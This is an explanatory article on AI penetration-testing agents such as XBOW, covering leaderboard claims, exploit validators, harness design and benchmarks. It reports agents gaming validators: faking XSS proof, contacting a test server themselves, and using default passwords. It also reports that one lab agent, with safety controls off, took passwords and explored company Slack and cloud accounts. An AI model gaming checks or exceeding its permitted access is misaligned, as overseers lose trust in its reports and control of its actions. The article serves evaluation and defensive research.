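# XBOW and other AI penetration-testing startups: their claims of automated exploitation

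## How XBOW reached first place on HackerOne

Human specialists have long sold penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Since 2025 a group of startups has offered AI agents that do much of this work in hours and prove each weakness with a working exploit. XBOW, a company based in Seattle, is the best known of them, mostly because it announced in June 2025 that its agent held first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to attack their systems and report what they find.

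A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is input or code that makes use of a vulnerability. Exploit development is the work of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which can take one web request or weeks of engineering. Web bugs are familiar types of flaws in web applications. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. In SQL injection, the attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary input such as a search box. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf, often to internal machines that outsiders cannot reach. Remote code execution (RCE) means the attacker can run commands on the server itself. It is strictly an outcome rather than a type of flaw, and usually the worst outcome. Memory-corruption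 bugs are a separate family of flaws in compiled software that let an attacker overwrite or misuse memory, and they are usually harder to exploit than web bugs.

The products consist of an AI model and a harness, software that gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Checking matters because language models produce false positives, which are plausible reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. An automated check called a validator confirms or rejects an agent's claim to have exploited something. Some validators look for a canary, a hard-to-guess string that the tester plants where only a successful attacker could read it.

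HackerOne hosts bug bounty programmes, which are organisations' standing offers to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, and vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), which accept the same reports but usually pay nothing. Much of the argument about XBOW's rank is over the fact that both kinds can count towards a place on the leaderboard.

### The company

Oege de Moor founded XBOW in January 2024. He had been a computer science professor at Oxford before GitHub bought his previous startup, Semmle, according to *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* by Sequoia Capital, an XBOW investor. XBOW (2026) credits him with creating GitHub Copilot, the AI coding assistant, and says engineers from the original Copilot team form the company's core. Nico Waisman, formerly head of information security at Lyft, recruited human hackers to help train XBOW's system. XBOW sells continuous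 testing of customers' applications as an alternative to hiring people for occasional tests.

Investors have put more than $270 million into XBOW. De Moor's *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (2025) announced a $75 million round on 24 June 2025, the same day that XBOW published its account of the HackerOne campaign. The announcement opened with the claim that XBOW's AI "now rivals and surpasses top-tier human hackers". That round brought total funding to $117 million. In March 2026, XBOW raised another $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion, bringing the total to $237 million (SecurityWeek, *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation*). Chowdhry's *XBOW* (2026) reported the latest investment, a $35 million extension of that round, on 7 May 2026. The backers include the venture arms of Accenture, Nvidia and Samsung. RegTech Analyst's *XBOW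 raises $35m Series C extension from tech giants* reported that the company had over 100 customers, including some of the new investors.

### The campaign, step by step

Before HackerOne, XBOW tested its agent on capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles with a hidden piece of data to retrieve), then on its own benchmark, then on open-source projects whose code the agent could read. HackerOne was harder because the agent would see only what any outsider sees. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company approached it.

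HackerOne lists hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup could attack. XBOW therefore began by using language models and some manual curation to work out from each programme's rules what outsiders may test. This failed at least once, when a programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. (pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) reports that running a scanner where a programme does not allow it now breaks HackerOne's code of conduct, however good the findings.) Software then expanded each permitted domain into its subdomains and scored them on signals such as login forms, firewalls, underlying technology and the number of reachable pages.

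Large organisations often run many near-copies of one site, such as a public version and several test versions, and a bug in one will probably be in the others. XBOW therefore grouped similar sites so that it could focus on distinct targets. It compared the sites' text with SimHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints, and compared screenshots in much the same way.

The agent began its attack only at this point. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, de Moor said that a person gives it a web address and perhaps login details, and it then works by itself and returns with exploits. Each task has a time budget. If a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers treat that as a sign the system needs adjusting. Validators then checked the agent's findings, and XBOW's security team reviewed those that passed before sending them to HackerOne.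 The programme's owner then decided whether to accept the report or close it.

In February 2025, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins cited XBOW as ranking 11th in the US, with 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical. By late June, the number of reports had risen to nearly 1,060.

### What the published numbers add up to

XBOW gave a breakdown of those reports' outcomes. The last column below shows the reputation points each outcome earns under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*. These points determine leaderboard rank.

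| Outcome | Reports | Meaning | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner accepted the report and dealt with the flaw | +7 |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw but had not resolved it | +7, lost if the report later closes as anything but resolved |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw | Between −5 and +2, depending on the earlier report |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw nothing that called for action | 0 |
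| Not applicable | 36 | The owner rejected the report or XBOW withdrew it | −5, or 0 if withdrawn |
| New | 33 | No decision yet | None yet |
| Pending | 125 | No decision yet | None yet |

The rows sum to 1,044, so about fifteen reports are missing from the breakdown. Excluding new and pending reports leaves 886 with a decision. Owners had resolved or triaged 433 of these, or 49%. That figure somewhat understates the share of real bugs, because a duplicate is normally a real bug that somebody else reported first. If duplicates count as real, the total rises to 641, or 72%.

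The true share of working exploits may be higher still. According to XBOW, many of the informative reports went to programmes that exclude flaws in third-party software or whole classes of bug, so owners could reject reports that were technically correct. Results varied a lot between programmes. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, one reader counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed ones at Disney, and 3 out of 43 at AT&T. Others attributed the gap to AT&T's longer list of exclusions, or to weaker competition at Disney because, they said, it pays no bounties.

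XBOW's own figures contradict the claim in its post that programme owners confirmed "every submission" as a real, actionable issue. Owners had not yet decided on 158 reports, and another 245 had ended as informative or not applicable. An XBOW employee made a more defensible claim in the same Hacker News discussion, that every report came with executable proof, though a proof can run and still show something the owner does not consider a vulnerability.

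For the 90 days before the announcement, XBOW listed 885 findings (54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity) and said programme owners had assigned the grades. Not all of these can be confirmed vulnerabilities. Even if every accepted, undecided and duplicate report, plus the fifteen or so missing ones, fell within those 90 days, the total would be only about 815, so at least 70 of the graded findings must have ended as informative or not applicable. Of the 885, 59% were medium and 6% critical. The critical share was far below the 20 in 65 that XBOW had reported earlier, as one might expect when a campaign expands to hundreds of reports a month.

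### Reputation and money

HackerOne ranks hackers by reputation, which bounties affect only indirectly. An accepted report earns 7 points whether or not it is paid, except in a category of programmes called Essential VDPs, where it earns none. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average, so a modest bounty from a programme that usually pays little can add as much reputation as a large one from a programme that usually pays well. Eight accepted reports to unpaid programmes outside the Essential VDP category are worth 56 points, about the same as one report with the top bounty bonus. According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the country table covers a chosen period and includes only people who have selected that country in their profile.

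TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. Prins confirmed in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW ranked first in the US, "measured by reputation".

Critics object that the points came from volume, and XBOW's own figures support them to a fair degree. The company said that most of its 303 triaged reports had gone to VDPs, so at least 152 of its 433 accepted reports, more than a third, went to programmes that usually pay nothing. One critic, a former security researcher, looked at XBOW's HackerOne profile in early 2026 and counted less than $40,000 in bounties since the account opened in February 2024, well below what professional bug hunters make. The critic was building a company in the same field and so had a reason to play down XBOW's results, but de Moor himself told CyberScoop that the agent's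 bounties had so far come to less than the cost of running it, though many payouts were still pending.

CyberScoop also reported, from an interview with Prins, that XBOW had "a reputation score of around 17", reflecting a focus on low- to medium-severity bugs. This figure is almost certainly XBOW's Impact, the average reputation per bounty, which runs from 0 to 50 according to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*. CyberScoop describes a nearly identical scale of 1 to 50. The figure can't be total reputation, because a HackerOne account starts with 100 points and 433 accepted reports at 7 points each would add about 3,000. It can't be Signal, the average reputation per report, because that cannot exceed 7. A bounty somewhat below a programme's average earns 15 points, so an Impact of 17 means that XBOW's paid findings were mostly ordinary by the standards of the programmes that bought them. The score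 excludes reports to unpaid programmes.

XBOW's earnings are consistent with its claim to first place, since it never said it had topped the table in earnings, but they weaken de Moor's broader claim that it surpassed top-tier human hackers. Many of those hackers look for a few serious flaws with high payouts, so a ranking that rewards hundreds of medium ones is a poor way to compare them with XBOW.

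### How autonomous the agent was

XBOW called its product "fully autonomous" and wrote that it needs no human input, but people worked on the programme rules before the agent started the campaign and on the findings after it finished. The rules Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots* in February 2025 forbade AI agents to operate fully autonomously and required human experts to investigate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission.

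*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) makes the most detailed case against calling XBOW autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches borrows a scale from self-driving cars, from level 0 (no tools) to level 5 (no human needed under any conditions), and places XBOW at level 3 to 4, which he calls semi-autonomous. His main argument is that a person who can veto a result is part of the system, even if the veto comes hours later. He also counts the people who wrote the prompts and built the tools as part of the system. He worries that buyers who believe the label will stop supervising the product just when it needs supervision. Mayoral-Vilches develops CAI, an open-source rival to XBOW, which he places at the same levels.

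Some of this goes too far. People design every program, so having a human designer doesn't make a system semi-autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches also takes the human review as evidence that the agent needed a safeguard, but HackerOne would have required the review even if the agent were flawless. The number of findings the reviewers rejected would be more useful, but XBOW's account of the campaign omits it, as a commenter in the discussion on frontpage pointed out. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was 0 to 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability. If that rate applies to the findings that reached the reviewers, they had fairly little to correct. The rate would not include any findings they dropped for being real but trivial.

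Casey Ellis, the founder of the competing platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the agent's workflow was "autonomous within the scope you set for it". That seems about right, since the evidence supports the claim that the agent attacked individual targets autonomously, but not that the whole campaign was autonomous.

### The split leaderboard and XBOW's exit

XBOW's original claim covered only the US leaderboard, but some of the press immediately overstated it. Help Net Security's *XBOW’s AI reached the top ranks on HackerOne* put the agent at number one on the "global leaderboard". Human bug hunters complained about competing with a company, and HackerOne agreed with them. In *Hacking in the Age of AI*, HackerOne announced separate rankings for individual researchers and for what it calls collectives, which include companies with AI agents. Prins told CyberScoop that many hackers use AI,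 but that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it.

XBOW itself adopted the word "global" on 18 August, when Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had reached first place worldwide for the second quarter. Waisman dated this to the previous week. It may well be a separate, later achievement, but Waisman does not say whether the ranking still included individuals, so XBOW may have been first only among companies. Waisman also announced that XBOW would stop pursuing the rank, and considered its founding question, whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, to be answered. XBOW would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release, but would keep using HackerOne to try out its most experimental features.

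## How a program checks that a finding is exploitable

In the HackerOne campaign, a validator had to confirm each of the agent's findings before XBOW's staff reviewed it. Some filter of this kind is necessary because most inputs on most websites are harmless. Even a detector that seldom misjudges a harmless input will raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### The base-rate problem

Dolan-Gavitt's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk that the XBOW researcher gave at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, illustrates this with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate, meaning that it comes back positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. Only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone who tests positive is ill:

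P(ill | positive) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

The top of the fraction is the share of all people who are ill and test positive. The bottom adds the share who are healthy and test positive. In a population of one million, 99 of the 100 ill people test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones, so only about 1% of positive results are right.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same example to software that watches computer logs for break-ins, assuming that 2 in 100,000 log entries came from an attack. If a detector caught every attack and misjudged only 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, a third of its alarms would still be false. If it caught only 70% of attacks, the share of correct alarms would fall only from 66% to 58%. That share depends mostly on how rarely the detector misjudges harmless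 cases.

The same goes for an agent that tries thousands of inputs. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is vulnerable and the agent recognises 99% of those. For nine in ten of its reports to be real, it can misjudge only about 1 harmless input in 90,000. (Security companies usually use "false-positive rate" for the share of reports that turn out to be wrong, which in the medical example is 99% rather than 1%. The rates below use that meaning.)

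Better models still produce false positives. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false-positive rate of about 30% with several of the newest models, though the rate fell as the company told them more about the software they were searching. Even correct reports take up their recipients' time. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports through its HackerOne programme in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

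### Evidence that ordinary code can test

An agent may not catch its own mistakes by trying out an attack. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that tried one, got the quotation marks in a command wrong, and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's.

XBOW has the agent supply a specific kind of evidence, which a validator made of ordinary, non-AI code then tests. The agent can choose how to produce the evidence, for example by encoding its request if an application expects encoded input, but it can't decide what counts as success. XBOW argued in its abstract for the talk (2025) that an agent can then make any number of attempts without adding to the work of human reviewers. That is true only if the validator is almost never wrong, because each attempt is another chance for the agent to hit on a gap in the validator.

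The table lists the main checks. An open redirect is a flaw that lets a link to a trusted site send the visitor to a different site. A cache stores copies of pages for later visitors, and in cache poisoning an attacker gets it to store a harmful copy.

| Type of flaw | What counts as proof | Owner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| File reading or RCE | The agent returns a canary from a file on the server | Needed |
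| SSRF | The agent returns a canary from an internal web server that it can't reach directly | Needed |
| SQL injection, with a canary | The agent returns a canary from the database | Needed |
| SQL injection, by timing | The database pauses for as long as the agent's request tells it to | Not needed |
| XSS | The agent's script runs in a browser that is on the target's site | Not needed |
| Open redirect | A link to the target's site takes a browser to a site that XBOW controls | Not needed |
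| Cache poisoning | An error that one request causes also appears in response to a normal request | Not needed |
| Access to private data | The agent returns a canary from another user's profile or an administrator's page | Usually needed, and a person must choose where to plant the canary |

Canaries give the strongest proof, since an agent can't realistically guess a long random string. One of XBOW's agents found an SSRF flaw in Apache Druid, a database system, by getting Druid to fetch a canary from an internal server. Canaries that people placed by hand also led to the discovery of a way around the access controls in Redmine, a project-management system. But a tester can't plant a canary on a stranger's server, so XBOW needed other checks for bug bounties.

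For XSS, the agent supplies a web address and the validator opens it in an automated browser. The validator then checks that the agent's script displayed a message while the browser was on the target's site.

For SQL injection, the agent can supply two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The validator sends both again and measures the difference in response times itself. This avoids taking the owner's data. XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* contrasts this method with the more obvious proof, a table of real usernames, which would mean that the testing tool had stolen customer data.

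The cache check compares a page's responses before and after the attack. The validator first sends a normal request ten times to establish what the page usually returns, and skips pages whose responses vary on their own. It then sends an altered request, which should produce an error, and repeats the normal one. If the normal request now returns the error, the cache has stored it. The validator varies its requests so that real visitors don't receive the stored error.

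Dolan-Gavitt also listed rougher checks for file reading, RCE, SQL injection and SSRF that work without the owner's help, but said they let through somewhat more false positives.

### The Docker Hub experiment

XBOW tried the method at scale on Docker Hub, a library of packaged software that anyone can download and run. The team collected about 25 million listings and ranked them by how likely each was to be a realistic web application. The ranking used download counts, stars, size and the date of the last update. It also used an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether the package looked like a mature web application that someone might attack.

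XBOW then ran the selected applications itself, planted canaries in them, and attacked each one 100 times for each of four goals: reading files or running commands, SQL injection (if the application had a database), XSS, and SSRF. The agents had an easier task than outsiders would, because XBOW gave them the application's files, including its code. The team also had to remove shortcuts such as default passwords, which agents had used to "solve" many targets by logging in as the administrator.

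By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Of these, 22 had received CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and 154 were pending. Those two figures add up to 176, and the talk includes no explanation for the discrepancy. XBOW had yet to report about 650 more findings. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the software's maintainers.

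Reflected XSS, in which the malicious script arrives in a link, made up 46% of the reports (about 80). Path traversal, a way of reaching files outside the folder an application should serve, made up 10.3%, open redirects 9.2%, and SSRF 8.0%. RCE made up 6.3% (about 11 reports) and SQL injection 0.6% (one report).

These counts include XBOW reports that maintainers had not confirmed. The maintainers of MapProxy, a mapping tool, had not replied 90 days after XBOW told them about a file-reading flaw. Some findings clearly mattered, though. One of Dolan-Gavitt's examples was a flaw involving malicious XML documents in GeoServer, which publishes map data. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a GeoServer flaw of the same type to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Expert Insights' *Critical GeoServer XXE Flaw Added To KEV Catalog* (2025) credits XBOW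 with reporting that flaw first. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-58360* (2025), rates its technical impact as partial.

### Where checking fails

Dolan-Gavitt described three occasions when an agent passed the XSS validator without finding XSS. In the first, the validator didn't check that the agent had supplied an ordinary web address, so the agent supplied a script instead, and the browser ran it without involving the target. In the second, XBOW had switched off the browser rule that stops one site from interfering with another, and the agent used this to tamper with the browser's history. In the third, the validator accepted a short, predictable number in the browser's log as proof that a script had run.

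ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes the same problem in a benchmark that tested whether agents could make a web application contact a forbidden server. The check recorded only that something had contacted the server. Agents based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept passing a difficult task because they contacted the server themselves. Ordinary code doesn't hallucinate, but in each of these cases it ran correctly and still gave the wrong answer because its author had not quite specified what an exploit must do.

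A check can also detect a real effect that the owner intended. Some applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the machine. An agent that returns a canary from such a machine passes the test by using an intended feature rather than a vulnerability.

Stricter checks reduce false positives but also miss real bugs. To confirm that an attacker can read files, a validator might require one request that returns a standard system file, but a false finding can easily pass this check. It could instead require a small program that returns any file the validator chooses. This is much harder to fake, but it would reject a real flaw that exposes only some files.

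XBOW's competitor Xint defends allowing some false positives. Leano (2026), in *Xint's False Positive Rate*, reports a rate below 25% and argues that a rate of zero would be a bad sign, since a tool that reports only what it can reproduce will miss bugs that need fixing. In a scan of the encryption library OpenSSL, Xint rated 17 possible vulnerabilities as critical, and its researcher confirmed 14. Leano has a product to sell, but the argument is sound for software owners who have time to investigate a few false alarms, though it works less well for an agent that sends hundreds of reports to strangers. XBOW partly addresses the risk of missing bugs, since its documentation describes a separate category of "informational" findings for possible problems that the product can't definitively exploit.

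Flaws in access control and business logic are the hardest to check. The standard example is the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), where a user can open someone else's invoice by changing a number in a request. The server's response looks normal, and it reveals a vulnerability only if that user isn't supposed to see the invoice. The same response could be fine in another application. Canaries help only where a person already knows that something should be private, and they don't cover flaws that let an attacker change things rather than read them.

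For IDORs, XBOW went back to using a language model. *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* (Muñoz, 2026) explains that the first version of the validator listed arguments for and against a finding and then decided. This worked better than the team had expected, but the model didn't know how the application was meant to behave. XBOW therefore added agents that log in under different roles, use the application normally and record what each role can do, so that the validator can compare a finding with their observations. Muñoz doesn't discuss the risk that, if the access controls are already broken, the agents may record a vulnerability as normal behavior. Muñoz writes that false positives fell significantly but gives no figures. *Tales from the Trace* (Losada Pita, 2026) reports that XBOW's agents have found real IDORs, including two previously unknown ones in the online-shop software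 Spree, which its developers fixed.

### The claim of zero false positives

XBOW's statements on false positives contradict one another. Dolan-Gavitt put "zero" in the title of a talk. XBOW tells customers in its documentation that validated findings contain "no false positives". Ziegler also claimed zero false positives in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (2026) and wrote that "deterministic logic decides what's real".

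De Moor told CyberScoop in 2025 that XBOW's false-positive rate was 0 to 10%, and XBOW wrote in its account of the HackerOne campaign that validation sometimes uses a language model. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, says that most of XBOW's checks are deterministic, but that those for complex business logic compare a finding with an AI-generated description of the threats to the application. XBOW's *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) advises buyers to be suspicious of promises of zero false positives.

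De Moor's range is the most believable of these. A rate near zero is plausible for canaries but much less plausible for rough checks or a language model's judgement.

An outside test fits that range. In spring 2026, the security consultancy Doyensec ran XBOW and a rival product, Aikido, on two open-source web applications that it had picked at random. Carettoni and Trummer's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* reports that 1 of XBOW's 32 findings and 2 of Aikido's 51 were false. Aikido paid for the study, but the result on false positives slightly favours XBOW, so the sponsorship gives little reason to doubt it. The small sample is a bigger limitation, since one error in 32 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. XBOW's documentation promises accuracy only for validated findings, so the error contradicts that promise only if XBOW had marked the finding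 as validated.

Language models may eventually do this job well. Dolan-Gavitt pointed out in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work. Elastic now uses AI agents to assess the reports it receives, and they agree with its human engineers 85% of the time. That is useful for sorting a queue, but far below the accuracy needed under the base-rate argument. XBOW still described deterministic validation as essential in its 2026 podcast *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*.

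### When the target misleads the agent

All these checks rely partly on the target's responses, which a defender can tamper with. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading responses affect an agent's own verification. They ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in Claude Code, a general-purpose agent harness, with instructions for penetration testing. They did not test XBOW's product, and the agents had no separate validator to confirm their findings.

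The target was Juice Shop, an online shop that its developers made vulnerable on purpose for training. The 450 runs formed 225 pairs. In one run of each pair, the agent saw the shop's true responses. In the other, a program between the agent and the shop altered certain responses after the shop had carried out the request, which left the vulnerability in place. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained the evidence and reported the flaw, and its record of actions supported the report.

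| Flaw | What the altered responses hid | Success with true responses | Success with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Successful attacks appeared to fail, every time | 44% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The first two views showed an empty basket that seemed to be the agent's own | 45.3% | 40% |
| Login token that leaks a scrambled password | The first token lacked the password | 84% | 58.7% |

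All five models scored zero on SQL injection. The misled agents kept trying, and in the typical pair, the misled agent took 14 more actions than its counterpart, 9 of them repeats. In 19 of the 75 misled runs, the agent tried a different approach, but none recovered the proof, although the researchers had confirmed that a working route existed. Doubling the time limit didn't help in a smaller test.

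The comparison between the three flaws is less informative because the deception about SQL injection never stopped, while the deception about the other two ended after one or two responses. Every alteration in the experiment hid a real vulnerability, so the results show that agents can miss bugs when the target's responses are misleading, but not how often they would report bugs that don't exist.

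A separate validator would probably have helped only partly. XBOW's timing check doesn't depend on the text of a response, so a false error message alone would not defeat it. But a validator tests only the evidence an agent submits, and the agent may submit none if it has classified its attack as a failure.

### What a passed check proves

If the validator is sound, a passed check proves that a particular effect occurred, such as a script running, a database pausing or a secret string coming back. It doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. A pause shows that an attacker can run commands on the database, but not whether the database holds anything valuable. Doyensec's testers disagreed with XBOW's severity rating for 10 of its 31 real findings, and considered 9 of those ratings too high. Most of those nine flaws had little real impact or could be exploited only by an administrator.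 Finding out what an attacker could do next means letting the agent go further, which is risky. When XBOW first tried this in its laboratory, it forgot to turn on the safety controls, and the agent took passwords from a server and began exploring the company's Slack and Amazon cloud accounts.

Passing the check does not show that an exploit would work reliably against a defended system. In the Docker Hub experiment, XBOW ran the applications itself, gave the agents the code and allowed 100 attempts per goal. An attacker may not have the code, and may face a firewall and defenders who notice the first few failed attempts. Showing that an exploit still works under those conditions would take repeated trials with the defences switched on.

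Finally, a validator can't detect bugs that the agent missed. In Doyensec's test, only 7 findings clearly matched between the two products, out of 49 real findings from Aikido and 31 from XBOW. The true overlap is probably larger, since the testers compared the lists only briefly. XBOW could also test with only one account at the time, which made access-control flaws harder to find. Even so, a customer who bought either product alone would probably have missed many vulnerabilities, although almost all the ones it reported would have been real.

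## What the products add to the AI models inside them

Validation is only one part of what a harness does. XBOW builds on other companies' AI models, and its competitors can buy access to many of the same ones, so the harness is most of what XBOW adds.

### The common design

XBOW divides a penetration test into many small tasks. According to XBOW, a customer names a target and can supply login details, documentation and source code. The product maps the application, and a coordinator decides what to test and in what order, then directs thousands of agents that attack in parallel. XBOW says that one of its maps showed 530 endpoints (addresses where an application accepts requests) when the customer had expected 15 to 30.

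The coordinator runs throughout the test, while each agent runs only briefly and has one narrow goal. Ziegler argues that an agent that starts fresh can't build on earlier mistakes, and that when one agent gets stuck, another may take a different route. Agents do struggle with long tasks. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five research systems and attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to poor planning, such as forgetting a password the agent had already discovered or committing too soon to one approach. Short-lived agents help with forgetting only if the coordinator passes on what earlier agents learned.

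XBOW's agents use ordinary commands, scripts, a browser and the company's own attack tools. XBOW also assigns different models to different tasks, partly because they find different things. The models' findings overlap by about a third, according to Ziegler and Knorps in *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*. Ethiack, a competitor, makes a similar distinction in *Strategy is Key* between models that plan well and models that carry out attacks well.

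Ziegler and Knorps also write that a "guardian", which combines fixed rules with a separate AI model, checks each command against safety limits before it runs. If it blocks a command, it identifies the limit that applies, and the agent makes a new plan. XBOW shuts down agents that keep proposing forbidden actions. Agents based on xAI's Grok 4.5 were blocked at least as often as agents based on several other models, but XBOW almost never had to shut them down, because they complied after being blocked.

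### How the firms differ

The table compares XBOW with four competitors, based on the companies' own descriptions or, for Armadin, a partner's description. APIs are interfaces that let other programs use an application.

| Product | What it attacks | What it offers as proof |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW | Live web applications and APIs, with source code as an optional aid | An exploit that a validator has confirmed |
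| NodeZero (Horizon3) | Company networks, cloud systems and web applications | The path of the attack, which the customer can replay after a fix |
| Xint (Theori) | Source code and live applications | A step-by-step explanation of how an attacker could trigger the flaw |
| Hadrian | Everything a company exposes to the internet | A successful action, such as logging in with a leaked password |
| Armadin | Internet-facing systems, including cloud systems | An attack path that its agents have shown to be exploitable |

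Horizon3 relies least on language models. It says NodeZero never uses generative AI to create or run exploits. NodeZero plans with a graph of facts it has confirmed about the network, and uses attacks that its developers tested in advance. Language models do supporting jobs, such as identifying important users, reading captured files and suggesting a next step when NodeZero gets stuck.

Horizon3 (2025) reported that NodeZero took over all of Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a simulated company network, in 14 minutes, and estimated that a human expert would need 12 to 16 hours. Horizon3 also counted over 50,000 vulnerabilities that NodeZero had found through a US National Security Agency programme for defence contractors. The GOAD result suggests that a harness can achieve a lot with prepared attacks when the network has familiar weaknesses, but it is poor evidence about flaws that nobody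 has prepared for. In December 2026, Horizon3 announced that its researchers had used Anthropic's Mythos, a language model, to find such a flaw in the file server Rejetto HFS.

Theori puts more weight on source code. *How Does Xint Compare to Other AI AppSec Solutions* (Leano, 2026) presents this as the main difference from XBOW, which can read code but tests only live applications. Xint's explanations are weaker proof than a working exploit. Leano also lists XBOW's false-positive rate as undisclosed, although de Moor gave CyberScoop a range in 2025.

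Theori's best-known results are in compiled software. *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025) reports that the company's code scanner found critical flaws in three databases without human help and beat every human team in the database category of a hacking contest. Xint also says that about an hour of scanning turned up Copy Fail, a serious flaw in Linux. A person chose which part of Linux to scan and wrote the prompt, and Infosecurity Magazine credits Theori researcher Taeyang Lee with finding the flaw using Xint Code.

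Hadrian begins by searching for every system a company has exposed, including ones it has forgotten. Meinke (2025), in *Presentation*, describes agents that find an exposed folder, pick out the files worth reading, extract passwords and try them on the company's other sites. Hadrian trains its own attack models on more than 100,000 hacking challenges, which Meinke says more than doubled their performance on internal tests. XBOW tells customers to avoid this approach, saying that a company that fine-tunes one model falls behind when better ones appear.

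Armadin is harder to assess. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* describes a service that lists a customer's exposed systems and then sends a coordinated "swarm" of agents to attack them. SecurityWeek quoted an Armadin executive who called the product "the ultimate attacker". Neither the partner's description nor the executive's launch-day boast is evidence of how well the agents perform.

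The firms can't be ranked by their results, because attacking a simulated network, a database and a customer's forgotten website takes different skills. Web applications are the exception, because XBOW published a set of challenges that many others have used.

### XBOW's benchmark and the human comparison

XBOW originally wanted the challenges so that it could compare its agent with human testers. According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the company had penetration-testing firms write 104 of them. Each is a small web application with a planted vulnerability and a hidden flag that the agent can obtain only by exploiting the vulnerability. XBOW says its agent matched a senior tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes.

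Twenty-eight minutes for 104 challenges is about 16 seconds each, so the agent must have worked on many at once. The comparison therefore shows that XBOW delivers results much sooner, but it shows only a tie in skill at solving puzzles. In a real penetration test, people also have to work out what is worth attacking, deal with defences and explain the results to the customer, and some applications have no vulnerabilities to find.

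XBOW's competitors now advertise scores of 92% to 96% on the same 104 challenges. pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) reports that 39 of these challenges no longer build in their original form because the software packages they depend on have decayed. Recent scores therefore come from repaired copies, which may differ from one company to the next.

### An ordinary coding agent on the same challenges

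A high score can come from a good harness or from a good model. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), of Kroda Labs, tried to separate the two in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They gave the challenges to coding agents that programmers use for everyday work. These agents could run code and use the attack tools on Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, but had no specialised planning, memory or validation. Each agent was given only the application's web address. The researchers planted a new random flag for every run so that an agent could not succeed by remembering an old one.

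In the first experiment, three agents each attempted the challenges twice, using the same model, GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. OpenAI's Codex solved 70 challenges in each run, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. Codex solved fewer when given security instructions. It solved 64 and 58 with a detailed prompt, and 60 and 68 with a rewritten system prompt, and both versions cost more to run.

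Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems that used nearly the same models. MAPTA divides the work between agents that coordinate, attack and validate. PentestGPT V2, which Deng and colleagues built, estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and drops those that look hopeless.

| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Codex, solved in at least one run | Specialised system |
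|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT V2, 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | No comparison |

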